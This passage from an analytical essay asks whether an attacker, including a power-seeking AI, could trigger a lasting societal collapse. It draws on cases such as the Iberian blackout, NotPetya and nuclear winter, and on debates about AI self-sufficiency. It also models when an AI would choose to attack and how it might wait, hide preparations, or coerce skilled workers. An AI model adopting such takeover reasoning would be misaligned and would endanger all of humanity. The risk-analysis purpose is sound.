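Success on Zero Energy meant gaining control of one fictional company's research computers. To cause a collapse, an attacker would have to use that kind of control to do serious damage at many organisations at nearly the same time. It would also have to pick organisations whose failure would spread, and do damage that people could not repair quickly. Cooling Tower comes a little closer because it involves industrial equipment, but no economy depended on that equipment. None of these tests measured whether an AI could find the weak point of a society.

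A society's weak points are also harder to find because an attacker learns slowly whether an attempt has worked. In a cyber range, a model can try something, see the result almost at once and try again, so it needs little foresight. The effect of damaging an industry may take months to appear, and other events can hide it. The Survey needed captured German records to establish that the raids on ball bearings had achieved little. Experimenting on a real economy would also alert its defenders.

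Simulation could replace some of these experiments. An AI might run a grid model, like the one Hines and colleagues used, many more times than a human team could, and look for combinations of failures that people had missed. It would still need accurate information about flows and equipment. For an economy, it would also need to predict how managers and officials would improvise, which the planners of the Schweinfurt raids failed to do.

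An attacker who doesn't know a system's weak points might make up for it by attacking more of the system. Bombers could attack only a few places in a day, whereas many copies of an AI could attack many networks at once. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, an attacker able to disable 39 percent of the nodes could cause a collapse without knowing which ones mattered. Doing this to real infrastructure would be far harder than repeating one successful break-in, because organisations use different equipment and many can run essential services by hand. Defenders can also use the same AI models to find and fix flaws first, and they have better access to their own systems than an outsider.

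## Whether societies stay down after a shock

People start repairing the damage after an attack. The trigger argument assumes that they will fail, so that a society pushed past a threshold keeps collapsing without further action by the attacker. Whether they fail depends on how fast they can repair the damage and whether it also stops them from working.

### Repair as feedback control

People who repair a society after a shock use feedback control. Grid operators watch the voltage and switch equipment on or off, and governments ration scarce goods. Shortages also raise prices, so buyers use less and sellers bring in more. None of them needs a full model of the failure. If an engineer restarts a power line and it trips again, she can try another route before anyone knows why the first one failed.

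A simple model shows when repair wins. Let D be the share of a system that is broken, a the share that attackers break each month, and r the speed of repair. Repair crews need something to fix, but they also need working equipment to fix it with, so suppose that they repair at a rate of rD(1 − D). Then

dD/dt = a − rD(1 − D)

If the attacks stop, a is zero and D shrinks towards zero from any starting point below 1, so in this model a single attack has no lasting effect unless it breaks everything (D = 1).

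If attacks continue, however, with r = 1 and a = 0.16, damage and repair balance at D = 0.2 and at D = 0.8. The lower value is stable, and the system keeps running with a fifth of it broken. The higher value is a threshold. If an extra push takes the damage past it, the crews can no longer keep up and the rest of the system fails too. If a is greater than r/4, damage outpaces repair from any starting point.

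The model may underestimate the effect of a single push. If crews can't work without some minimum of fuel, electricity and telephone service, one large push could be enough. A comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same exception for a disturbance that disables the controllers. Recent disasters give some idea of how often that happens.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. According to Digital Substation, a trade website, this cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the official investigation.

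The fault was a cascade driven by high voltage. Voltage in a grid depends on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. If too little equipment absorbs it, the voltage rises. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power, but they had protective devices that disconnected them if the voltage rose too far. Each disconnection left less equipment absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

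ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the final report, says that three groups of mostly solar and wind generators in Spain disconnected within 20 seconds. Together they had been producing 2,010 megawatts, only about 8 percent of Spain's demand. Within the next four seconds, the power lines linking Spain to France and Morocco also disconnected.

The operators' own corrections contributed to the failure. Earlier that day, they had used a standard procedure to damp oscillations, or rhythmic swings in the flow of power. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Because voltage had dipped during the oscillations, they had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators switch these by hand, and by 12:32 they had connected only about 58 percent of the available capacity,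 with no time to connect the rest. An automatic defence plan then cut off customers, which helps when a grid has too little generation but couldn't correct excessive voltage.

Feedback control therefore failed during the cascade, mainly because it was too slow, but it worked much better afterwards. A small area of south-west France lost power very briefly, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Engineers then created "black-start islands", small sections of grid around power stations that can start without an outside supply, and joined them together. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight of these islands by 15:30, although some of the first attempts had failed and certain lines kept tripping.

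Portugal's transmission grid was fully working again by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00. The operators ended the blackout overnight without knowing what had caused it. The experts published their explanation almost eleven months later, and found many interacting causes.

An attacker would have struggled to plan such a combination of causes. But the blackout also shows that losing a small part of a grid may be enough to bring down the rest, so an attacker who happened to strike when the grid was already under strain might cause a collapse without planning it.

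### The CrowdStrike outage

The Iberian failure spread from one generator to the next, whereas in the CrowdStrike outage a single mistake reached millions of computers directly. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Machines that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC crashed, according to SC Media.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update had crashed 8.5 million devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* (2024) notes that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but CrowdStrike's customers included many essential services. Hospitals cancelled operations, airlines grounded planes, and some American emergency call centres went down for several hours (Communications of the ACM describes all three). The fault could not spread from one computer to another,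 but its effects reached people who had never heard of CrowdStrike, because they depended on its customers.

CrowdStrike stopped new crashes by withdrawing the update, but technicians then had to restart many of the affected machines by hand. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* reports that most were working within a week, and puts the estimated losses of the largest American companies at more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) puts the share back online at about 99 percent by 29 July, when the remaining gap was no larger than the usual weekly variation. These recovery figures are the company's own, and they count running computers, not businesses that had caught up with their work. Delta, the hardest-hit airline, did not return to normal until 25 July, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO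 Kurtz*.

The CrowdStrike outage is worrying because an attacker who corrupted a trusted update could reach thousands of organisations without searching each one for weak points. Such an attack would probably be harder to repair than the outage, because CrowdStrike wanted its customers to recover and could tell them what to fix, and their data survived. A malicious update could destroy the data, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017, or damage the backups first.

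### Ukraine's power system

Ukraine is a harder test, because Russia has attacked its power system repeatedly since 2022 and has changed its methods as Ukrainians adapted. The International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's energy security* reports that the country lost 19 gigawatts of generating capacity to occupation, destruction and damage in the first year of the war. After more attacks in spring 2024, 12 gigawatts remained. Ukraine restored 3 gigawatts before the following winter, and by October 2025 its energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts.

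Then Russia destroyed much of what engineers had rebuilt. At the height of the attacks in the winter of 2025–26, Ukraine had 10.5 to 12 gigawatts of conventional capacity and an estimated peak demand of about 18 gigawatts, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. These figures may not all count the same kinds of plant, but they show capacity falling with attacks and rising with repairs.

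The grid kept working because operators cut off neighbourhoods on a timetable, crews repaired damaged equipment from stockpiles, and traders bought electricity abroad. On 17 January 2026, Ukraine raised the maximum price on its main electricity market. Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter* reports that imports then rose from an average of 775 megawatts to more than 1,700. Cold weather and new damage may account for part of the increase, but before the change importers had little reason to buy power they would have to sell at a loss. Even at their peak of about 2,080 megawatts, imports could fill only about a third of the gap between demand and conventional capacity.

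In autumn 2026, Russia began attacking the grid in a way that makes repair harder. ABC Color's *Los ataques rusos y la llegada del invierno ponen a prueba* (2026) reports more than 1,200 attacks between September and the start of December, or about 14 a day. Earlier attacks had concentrated on large power stations and key substations. The new ones hit hundreds of smaller substations and lines in several regions at once, apparently to split up the national grid.

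On 7 November, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was generating more electricity than it consumed, yet damaged substations were causing serious shortages (Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*). Russia has also struck repair crews while they work (UA.News' *Shmyhal Named the Regions Most Severely Affected by Attacks*). In the repair model, Russia has been trying to raise a and lower r together. Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, thinks the attacks are overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage (ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026)).

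On 1 December, ABC Color reported that the attacks had not isolated any part of the country from the grid, although scheduled cuts could last 14 hours and some consumers in eleven regions had no power. Crews restored power to nearly 15 million consumers in November, though this total may include many people more than once.

DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, forecasts that Ukraine would be short of power in 8 percent of hours through the end of March 2027 if the weather is moderate and there are no major new losses of generation. If Russian attacks intensify, that rises to 68 percent (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*). The lower figure leaves out damage to substations, which is currently a main cause of the power cuts.

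Much of the harm has already lasted for years, and large equipment is slow to replace. The previous winter, hundreds of thousands of people went without heat and hot water for weeks while temperatures fell below −20°C. Judged by electricity alone, Ukraine would come close to meeting the definition of a collapse, but its government, banks, railways and food supply still function. Damaging the grid this much has also taken thousands of strikes by a large military power that watches the results and chooses new targets, as the Allies did over Germany.

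### COVID-19

Ukraine could import electricity and equipment because its neighbours were not under the same attack. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, so it is a better test of whether countries can recover when all of them are in trouble. The World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020.

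Economic effects spread from one sector to another. In March 2020, frightened investors sold even American government bonds, usually among the safest assets, to raise cash. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, stopped this by buying bonds and lending on an enormous scale. Other problems took much longer to fix. Carmakers that expected low sales cancelled their orders for computer chips, and when customers returned, chipmakers had already promised their capacity to other buyers. As a result, the industry built millions fewer cars in 2021.

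Forecasts of Covid-19 were unreliable more than a few weeks ahead, so many governments controlled it by feedback, often clumsily. They tightened restrictions when hospitals filled up and relaxed them when admissions fell. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first well-tested vaccines before the end of the year. World output passed its 2019 level in 2021. Almost every country maintained its electricity, food supply and public order throughout.

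Some of the damage from COVID-19 lasted, and the response to the pandemic caused part of it. Many children learned less while their schools were closed, and some people remained ill long after their infections. The virus still circulates. But it killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and most of the dead were past working age. A disease that killed a tenth of power station workers, or frightened most of them into staying at home, would have been a much harder test of society's ability to recover.

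### How long states last

These recoveries all happened within a few years, and a society could come through several shocks while becoming slowly weaker. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, looked for signs of this in the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. For each age t, it estimates the hazard

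h(t) = (states that end at age t) / (states that reach age t)

Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest several possible reasons, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity. If states did not weaken with age, the risk would stay constant. A state with a 5 percent risk of ending in each decade would then have a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of lasting 200 years, and its prospects after 200 years would be as good as on the day it began.

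Two biases could distort this pattern. States that lasted only a few years leave fewer traces, so historians may have missed many of them, which would make young states look safer than they were and exaggerate the rise in risk. On the other hand, if some states were fragile from the beginning, they would tend to end early and leave the robust ones behind. This would hide some of the effect of ageing and might also help explain why the risk levels off.

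If states do weaken with age, the minimal critical shock probably shrinks, so an attacker could succeed with a shock that would have failed a century earlier. However, the data record when states ended but not the size of the shocks that ended them. The data also come from agricultural societies, and the age of a modern state is harder to define because infrastructure can outlast a regime. France has had five republics since 1792, and the fifth inherited power stations built before it began.

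A state can also end without its society collapsing. A conqueror may replace the ruling family and leave the farms, towns and tax collectors as they were. Luke Kemp, who worked on the same study, wrote *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies built on domination rise and fall. He argues that rulers suffered most from the falls, and that many of their subjects became better off because they no longer had to pay heavy taxes or do forced labour. Part of his evidence is that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of the western Roman Empire.

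Skeletons are useful evidence because the written sources came mostly from elites, who had reason to describe the loss of their power as a disaster for everyone. But average height can also rise because war and disease have killed many people. Each survivor then has more land and food, and the dead don't lower the average. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and wages rose afterwards in many places. Most of the kingdoms it struck survived, so even fairly simple states could withstand losses that large.

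Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be as mild as past ones. A Roman peasant still knew how to grow food after the empire fell, while most people in rich countries depend on specialists and long supply chains. Weapons are also far more destructive now. His history therefore gives an attacker little reason to expect lasting damage, but it is also weak evidence that a modern society would recover.

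### Recovery after a collapse

Historians have no example of a global collapse, so research on recovery from one relies on argument and analogy. Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) connects the study of historical collapses with that of existential catastrophe, which means either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A collapse might lead to existential catastrophe if the survivors died out, never rebuilt, or rebuilt a society that was permanently worse. Estimating how many people would survive is therefore only part of assessing this risk.

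In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of the population, some of which also destroyed infrastructure or changed the climate. She thought it unlikely that the survivors would die out in the following decades, partly because they would inherit the supplies of the dead. If a country had enough stored food to feed everyone for six months and 90 percent of its people died, the rest could live on that food for five years, as long as it survived the catastrophe, didn't spoil, and was within reach. That would give them time to learn to farm.

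Rodriguez's reasoning suggests that survivors could feed themselves, but restoring industry would be much harder. They would have books and scrap metal that the first industrial societies lacked, but earlier generations would have used up much of the easily extracted coal and oil. Nobody has good evidence about whether the books and scrap metal would make up for the lost fuel. Historical collapses provide little evidence, because the people of a fallen state could usually trade with neighbours who had kept their skills and tools.

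### Attacks designed to defeat repair

Defenders of the trigger argument can fairly reply that none of these shocks was a worldwide attack designed to prevent recovery. CrowdStrike made a mistake and then helped correct it. Viruses don't infect people according to how much harm their absence would cause. Russia does attack repair crews, but only in Ukraine, which can still buy equipment from abroad. ABC Color reports that the European Union and 21 countries have contributed €868 million to Ukraine's energy support fund.

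An attacker who struck worldwide could remove much of this help. Spain recovered more quickly because it could draw power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. If every large grid had failed at once, each would have had to restart without outside power, and engineers everywhere would have needed the same spare parts. Large transformers would be especially hard to replace because factories build them slowly and often to order. If an attacker destroyed more of them than the world's factories could replace in several years, the speed of repair would depend on those factories, which also need electricity.

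This possibility is the best reason not to read too much into past recoveries. In the repair model, it would make r fall as the damage spread, so a push might cross a threshold that no recent shock has come near. But relying on it makes the argument harder to defend, because an attack that hit most countries at once, destroyed scarce equipment and kept crews from replacing it would have to be very large and carefully aimed. The attacker would need to anticipate how people would try to recover, even if it didn't need to know what society would come next.

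These cases are also subject to survivorship bias, since we can only study shocks that humanity survived. But that bias mainly affects evidence about extinction, and it can't explain why the Iberian grid recovered overnight.

The recent cases are strong evidence that a push can cause serious disruption without much foresight. The Iberian blackout and the CrowdStrike outage happened without an attacker. The cases also give reason to think an ordinary disruption is less likely to turn into a lasting collapse, although four prominent cases are too few to estimate a rate, and in Ukraine a persistent enemy has kept one vital system damaged for years.

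The older record shows that political orders quite often end for good, but it rarely shows that a single shock ended an otherwise healthy one. There is almost no direct historical evidence about extinction in either direction. People survived every past collapse, but those collapses were regional. Someone who wanted to kill every survivor would also have to meet RAND's condition of being able to continue without people.

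## Whether the damage reaches the attacker

An attacker may depend on the society it wants to bring down, or on other places the damage would reach. A collapse could then ruin the attacker too, even if nobody retaliates. This might protect a society that has no other defence, because anyone able to trigger a collapse would have a reason not to. Human attackers already face this problem in computer attacks and nuclear war. It may be worse for an AI that needs people to keep its computers running.

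### NotPetya

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya disabled computers across Ukraine and then around the world. In a February 2018 statement, the White House blamed the Russian military and described the attack as part of a continuing effort to destabilise Ukraine. The Kremlin denied involvement, according to NDTV.

The attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a program many firms in Ukraine used for their tax returns, and sent out NotPetya through the program's update system. Once inside a network, the malware spread between computers without further instructions, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back.

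Many multinational companies had offices in Ukraine, and their internal networks carried the malware abroad. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). CNN (2018) lists the drugmaker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the food company Mondelez among the other victims. The White House put the damage in the billions of dollars in its statement, and Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time, later put it at more than $10 billion.

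The security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. The estimate probably refers to infected computers, which a security firm can count, rather than financial losses, which were very large elsewhere.

Some of the harm came back to Russia. Rosneft, the state-controlled oil company, and Evraz, a steelmaker, reported attacks on their computers on the first day. Rosneft switched to a backup system and kept producing oil. Neither company reported losses close to Maersk's.

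The attackers could have protected some Russian computers by putting a file with a particular name in the Windows folder beforehand, because NotPetya stopped running if it found that file. But doing this at thousands of companies might have given the attack away.

People who release an attack they can't control may harm their own side, but NotPetya is poor evidence that this risk restrains anyone. Whoever planned it either did not foresee the spread or accepted it, and outsiders can't tell which. The harm to Russia was also too small to have given the planners much reason to hold back, even if they had foreseen it.

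### Self-assured destruction

A nuclear attack could harm the attacker much more. Mutual assured destruction, which restrained both superpowers during the Cold War, depends on retaliation. *Self-assured destruction* (Robock and Toon, 2012) argues that the climate effects alone could make an attack by the United States or Russia suicidal. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan thought that even if the United States won a nuclear war with little damage at home, smoke from its enemies' burning cities could threaten its survival (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*).

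*Asia Treads the Nuclear Path* (2017), by Toon, Robock and colleagues, explains how a nuclear attack would harm the country that launched it. Bombs set cities on fire, and the separate fires merge into firestorms, which suck in air and send up huge columns of smoke. Once the smoke is about 10 kilometres up, sunlight heats it and it rises further. Above 20 kilometres no rain falls to wash it out, so it stays for years and spreads around the world. The smoke cools the ground by blocking sunlight, and it heats the upper atmosphere, which destroys ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Harvests then shrink in many countries, including the one that attacked.

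Their main example is a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. By Robock and Toon's figures, the 100 bombs have about 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. Toon and colleagues assume that each bomb starts a firestorm and that the fires produce slightly more than 5 million tons of smoke. In the climate simulation they use, frosts shorten the growing season at middle latitudes by 10 to 40 days a year for five years, and temperatures stay below normal for more than 25 years.

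In crop models, the loss over the first five years is 20 percent for American maize and 38 percent for Chinese winter wheat. Toon and colleagues suggest that world grain production might fall by 20 percent, which would remove 73 days' worth of grain from each year's supply. Since world stocks would last less than 70 days at the normal rate of consumption, they would run out within the first year. Toon and colleagues cite an estimate that two billion people who are already poorly fed might die.

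This reasoning leaves out some ways to adapt. Farmers feed about a third of the world's grain to animals, and people could eat much of it instead if governments acted quickly. A rich attacker could also outbid poorer countries for the remaining food, so it might suffer much less than they would.

A war between the United States and Russia could produce far more smoke. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated the effects of 50 million and 150 million tons of smoke. The larger amount cooled the world by 7 to 8°C on average for several years, and the smaller amount by about half as much. According to Eos, a later simulation of a large war found that cooling approached 10°C after two or three years and sunlight at the surface fell by about 75 percent.

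These simulations are only indirect evidence about a first strike that meets no retaliation. The largest amounts of smoke come from a war in which both countries burn each other's cities, whereas in a first strike only one side would fire. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation would also aim many warheads at missile silos and other remote sites, where there is less to burn. The 50-million-ton case is probably closer to a one-sided attack on cities, and the cooling it causes would still be disastrous for the attacker's own farms.

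### The dispute over soot

All these results depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay up. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, examined this in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireballs, fires and climate for the same war between India and Pakistan.

One modelling study placed 5 million tons of soot high in the atmosphere and found much the same climate effects as earlier studies. But its simulated fires made only about 3.7 million tons, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removes it, so the effect on the climate was much smaller. The studies therefore largely agree on what soot would do high in the atmosphere and disagree mainly about whether it would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*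 (2020) traces this disagreement to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn, so no firestorm could form. A third study of the same war, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), partly supports them. ZME Science reports that the study's simulated fires cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C when they burned dense city districts, but had little or no effect when they burned suburbs.

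Ross argues that scientists' views generally correlate with where they work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. The third study doesn't fit this pattern well. It came from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, but found that the cooling could be substantial. Where scientists work is a reason to check their assumptions, but we can't use it to determine how high smoke rises.

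The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the evidence without doing any modelling of its own. It describes soot emissions as highly uncertain and finds that existing fire models often can't predict how high the smoke from intense city fires would rise. Every later step, from climate to crops to trade, adds more uncertainty. The report also notes that some earlier studies assumed countries would use all their warheads, when about half is more likely.

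This uncertainty does not remove the danger for a country considering a first strike. If its leaders think there is a one in three chance that the higher soot estimates are right, striking would mean accepting the same chance of ruining their own harvests for years. That risk can restrain them only if they consider it. Robock and Toon complain that military planners treat environmental effects as collateral damage. Ross writes that the US Defense Department's assessments have covered only immediate effects, such as blast and local fallout. However, Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had spurred him to act against the arms race, although leaders are not always reliable about their own motives.

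### An AI that needs people

An AI could harm itself even more directly by killing the people who keep it running. Jeffrey Heninger makes this argument in AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.) Eliezer Yudkowsky had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dying within the same second, and Heninger replies that both sides in a conflict can lose.

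AI systems need electricity, and people run the power plants, replace broken parts and manufacture the replacements. Heninger estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few organisations, scattered around the world, can carry out each step. Much of their knowledge is tacit, learned by engineers through apprenticeship and experience and never fully written down.

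The electricity would fail long before the chips. A data centre's backup generators usually have enough fuel for a few days at most. If chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, the share still working after ten years is e^(−10/6), or about 19 percent. The average might be longer than six years, because many owners replace working chips when newer ones become cheaper to run.

Heninger writes about everyone dying, but a collapse that left most people alive could do similar harm to an AI. Chipmakers need trade between distant countries, and power station workers need food, wages and spare parts.

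One objection Heninger considers is that a very capable AI could work out how to run the whole supply chain itself. He accepts that it might, but says it could not be confident without practice, so an AI that killed everyone before testing its skills would be risking its own future. Even robots as dexterous as people would not be enough, since most people have suitable hands for this work and would still find the skills hard to learn.

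The AI could practise first, but Heninger thinks people would notice. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but it is much easier to tell whether it is making chips or maintaining its own power grid. This argument is weaker if people want the AI to practise. Automated factories could be very profitable, so an AI might learn these skills openly as part of its ordinary work.

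An AI might also persuade or force skilled people to work for it until it could replace them. Heninger answers that the AI would need cooperation from everyone with a relevant skill, in many countries, which is harder than winning over a small group of its choosing. But these people already do the work for wages, and as long as the economy functions, most of them wouldn't need to know that an AI plans to replace them.

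Finally, an AI might not care about its own survival. Heninger replies that the scenario he is criticising assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it could not pursue if it no longer existed. An AI without such goals would have less reason to gather resources and power, and so less reason to kill everyone. He admits that an AI might kill others and itself, as people sometimes do, but he calls this "potential murder-suicide" and distinguishes it from the more common worry that an AI would kill people as a step towards lasting power. On his argument, a power-seeking AI has a reason to wait, but an attacker that accepts its own destruction does not.

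A reader commented that Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view and had therefore missed obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. The reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time and thought the interesting question was how long.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines when this dependence would end in *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026). A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the machinery it already has, even if every person suddenly died.

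The AI systems would first have to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings, probably by operating large numbers of robots. More efficient software would let them run some extra copies, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power plants. Over longer periods, they would need to replace exhausted materials and protect themselves from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra writes that today's systems clearly can't do all this, and that if they killed everyone before they could, they would be "taking themselves down with us".

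Cotra's definition requires machinery as well as ability. An AI that knew how to maintain a power grid but had no robots to do the work would not qualify. She doubts that such a gap between ability and machinery would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk (2026), Cotra debates her forecast for self-sufficient AI with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars. Cotra thinks such AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

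Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks robots can't yet handle objects nearly as well as people, use too much energy, and break down too often. Six years before the interview, he saw small delivery robots working well at a university and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they are still uncommon. Once someone builds a humanoid robot that can do what people do, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion of them. Cotra thinks the main weakness of current robots is probably their software, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful.

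The time needed to build enough robots depends on how many are required. As a rough calculation, if factories make 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made 10,000 × (2^10 − 1), or about 10 million, after ten years. That could be enough on Cotra's view, since she speaks of an AI population that needs millions of bodies. Making 100 million would take about 13 years, and a billion would take nearly 17, even if none of the robots wore out.

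They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems to do these workers' jobs, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She adds that instead of relying on robots, a superintelligence might design tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee thinks those could also take decades to develop.

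The number of people an AI needs could fall a long way before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions. If the number dropped to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of willing or coerced people. Lee agrees that an AI might run a society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. But he thinks it would need far more than a few thousand workers, because the jobs are in so many places. If a machine breaks at a mine in Chile, somebody at that mine has to fix it.

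### Rebuilding from scavenged parts

An AI might survive without a working economy if it could rebuild one later. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended this possibility in an online exchange with a critic. He imagined that everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also repair each other and build more robots from scavenged parts.

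The critic expected this equipment to fail within weeks or months without modern industry, mainly because the power grid would go down. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need the grid. He wrote that solar cells can work for 30 years and that chips may last for decades if the robots keep them cool and free of dust. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a skilled engineer could solve this with car batteries and other common parts. The critic then accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

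They still disagreed about how many chips an AI would need. Byrnes assumed one chip could run an AI as capable as a person, while the critic expected the first dangerous systems to need much more computing power. A data-centre chip can use about 700 watts. A 400-watt rooftop panel might average 70 watts over a year, so running one chip continuously would take about ten panels, plus batteries. An AI that fits on one chip could therefore keep running on solar power from the roof of one house, whereas one that needs a thousand chips would have to find and connect about 10,000 panels.

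Byrnes also argued that the AI could start with a much simpler chip industry than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs low. It could use electron-beam lithography, which draws each pattern on the chip with a beam of electrons. The machines are slow, but an AI with no competitors could wait, and he considers them far easier to build than those in leading factories. Nobody has tried to build an industry this way, so there is little evidence about how long it would take.

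His example also leaves no people to interfere. If a collapse left survivors, they would want the same panels, batteries and tools as the AI, and they might destroy it if they blamed it for the disaster. They might also agree to maintain its equipment in return for help.

An AI could avoid relying on scavenged parts by preparing beforehand. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI secretly takes power in one country, builds robots and chip factories there, and only then attacks everyone else. The post suggests that construction might take around a year and says that hiding it could be difficult. This plan would protect the attacker, but it requires far more work than triggering a collapse.

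### When shared damage restrains an attacker

Shared damage restrains an attacker only if the attacker expects the damage, cares about it and can't insulate itself. A simple model combines these conditions. Let V be the value an attacker places on its future if it does not attack, and G the value if it attacks and survives the aftermath. Its own ruin counts as zero. If it believes that it would survive with probability b, attacking looks better when

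bG > V

or, equivalently, when b is greater than V/G. With V = 60 and G = 100, the attacker holds back unless it thinks its chance of survival is above 60 percent. An AI that expects people to delete it, like the one Barten and Martin describe, has much less to lose. If V is only 5, it will attack on any chance above 5 percent.

Self-sufficiency raises an AI's chance of surviving a collapse. Suppose an AI needs 50 services from people, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of continuing after a collapse. The chance that all of them continue is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If robots reliably take over 45 of the services, the chance that the other five continue is about 77 percent. The attacker with V = 60 would then attack, even though it still depended on people for a tenth of the services. The restraint can therefore disappear well before an AI is fully self-sufficient.

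Self-sufficiency also affects how much the attacker gains if it survives. In a separate article for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of an industry. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep producing without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. An AI that attacked when its supply chain had only reached adequacy might survive, but it would lose most of its capacity to grow, so G would be low. If it attacked at supremacy, it would lose no output by doing without people.

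An AI that expects to reach these later stages may wait for them. Its dependence on people would then delay an attack without preventing it, and the length of the delay would depend on whether Cotra or Lee is closer to the truth.

An attacker decides whether to trigger a collapse based on its estimated chance of surviving it, and that estimate may be wrong. If an AI puts its chance at 80 percent when it is really 10 percent, it will attack, and nine times out of ten it will destroy itself along with the society. Such mistakes are easy to make. The planners of the Schweinfurt raids overestimated how much German industry depended on a steady supply of ball bearings. An AI could underestimate how much its own supply chain depends on people by overlooking a part or skill they had always provided. A government that trusted the lowest soot estimates could similarly underestimate how much a nuclear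 first strike would harm its own country.

An AI could also underestimate its independence and hold back from an attack it would have survived. This error protects people, but they can't rely on it if many AI systems can attack, because one overconfident system could cause the damage.

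## Which goals an uncontrolled collapse can serve

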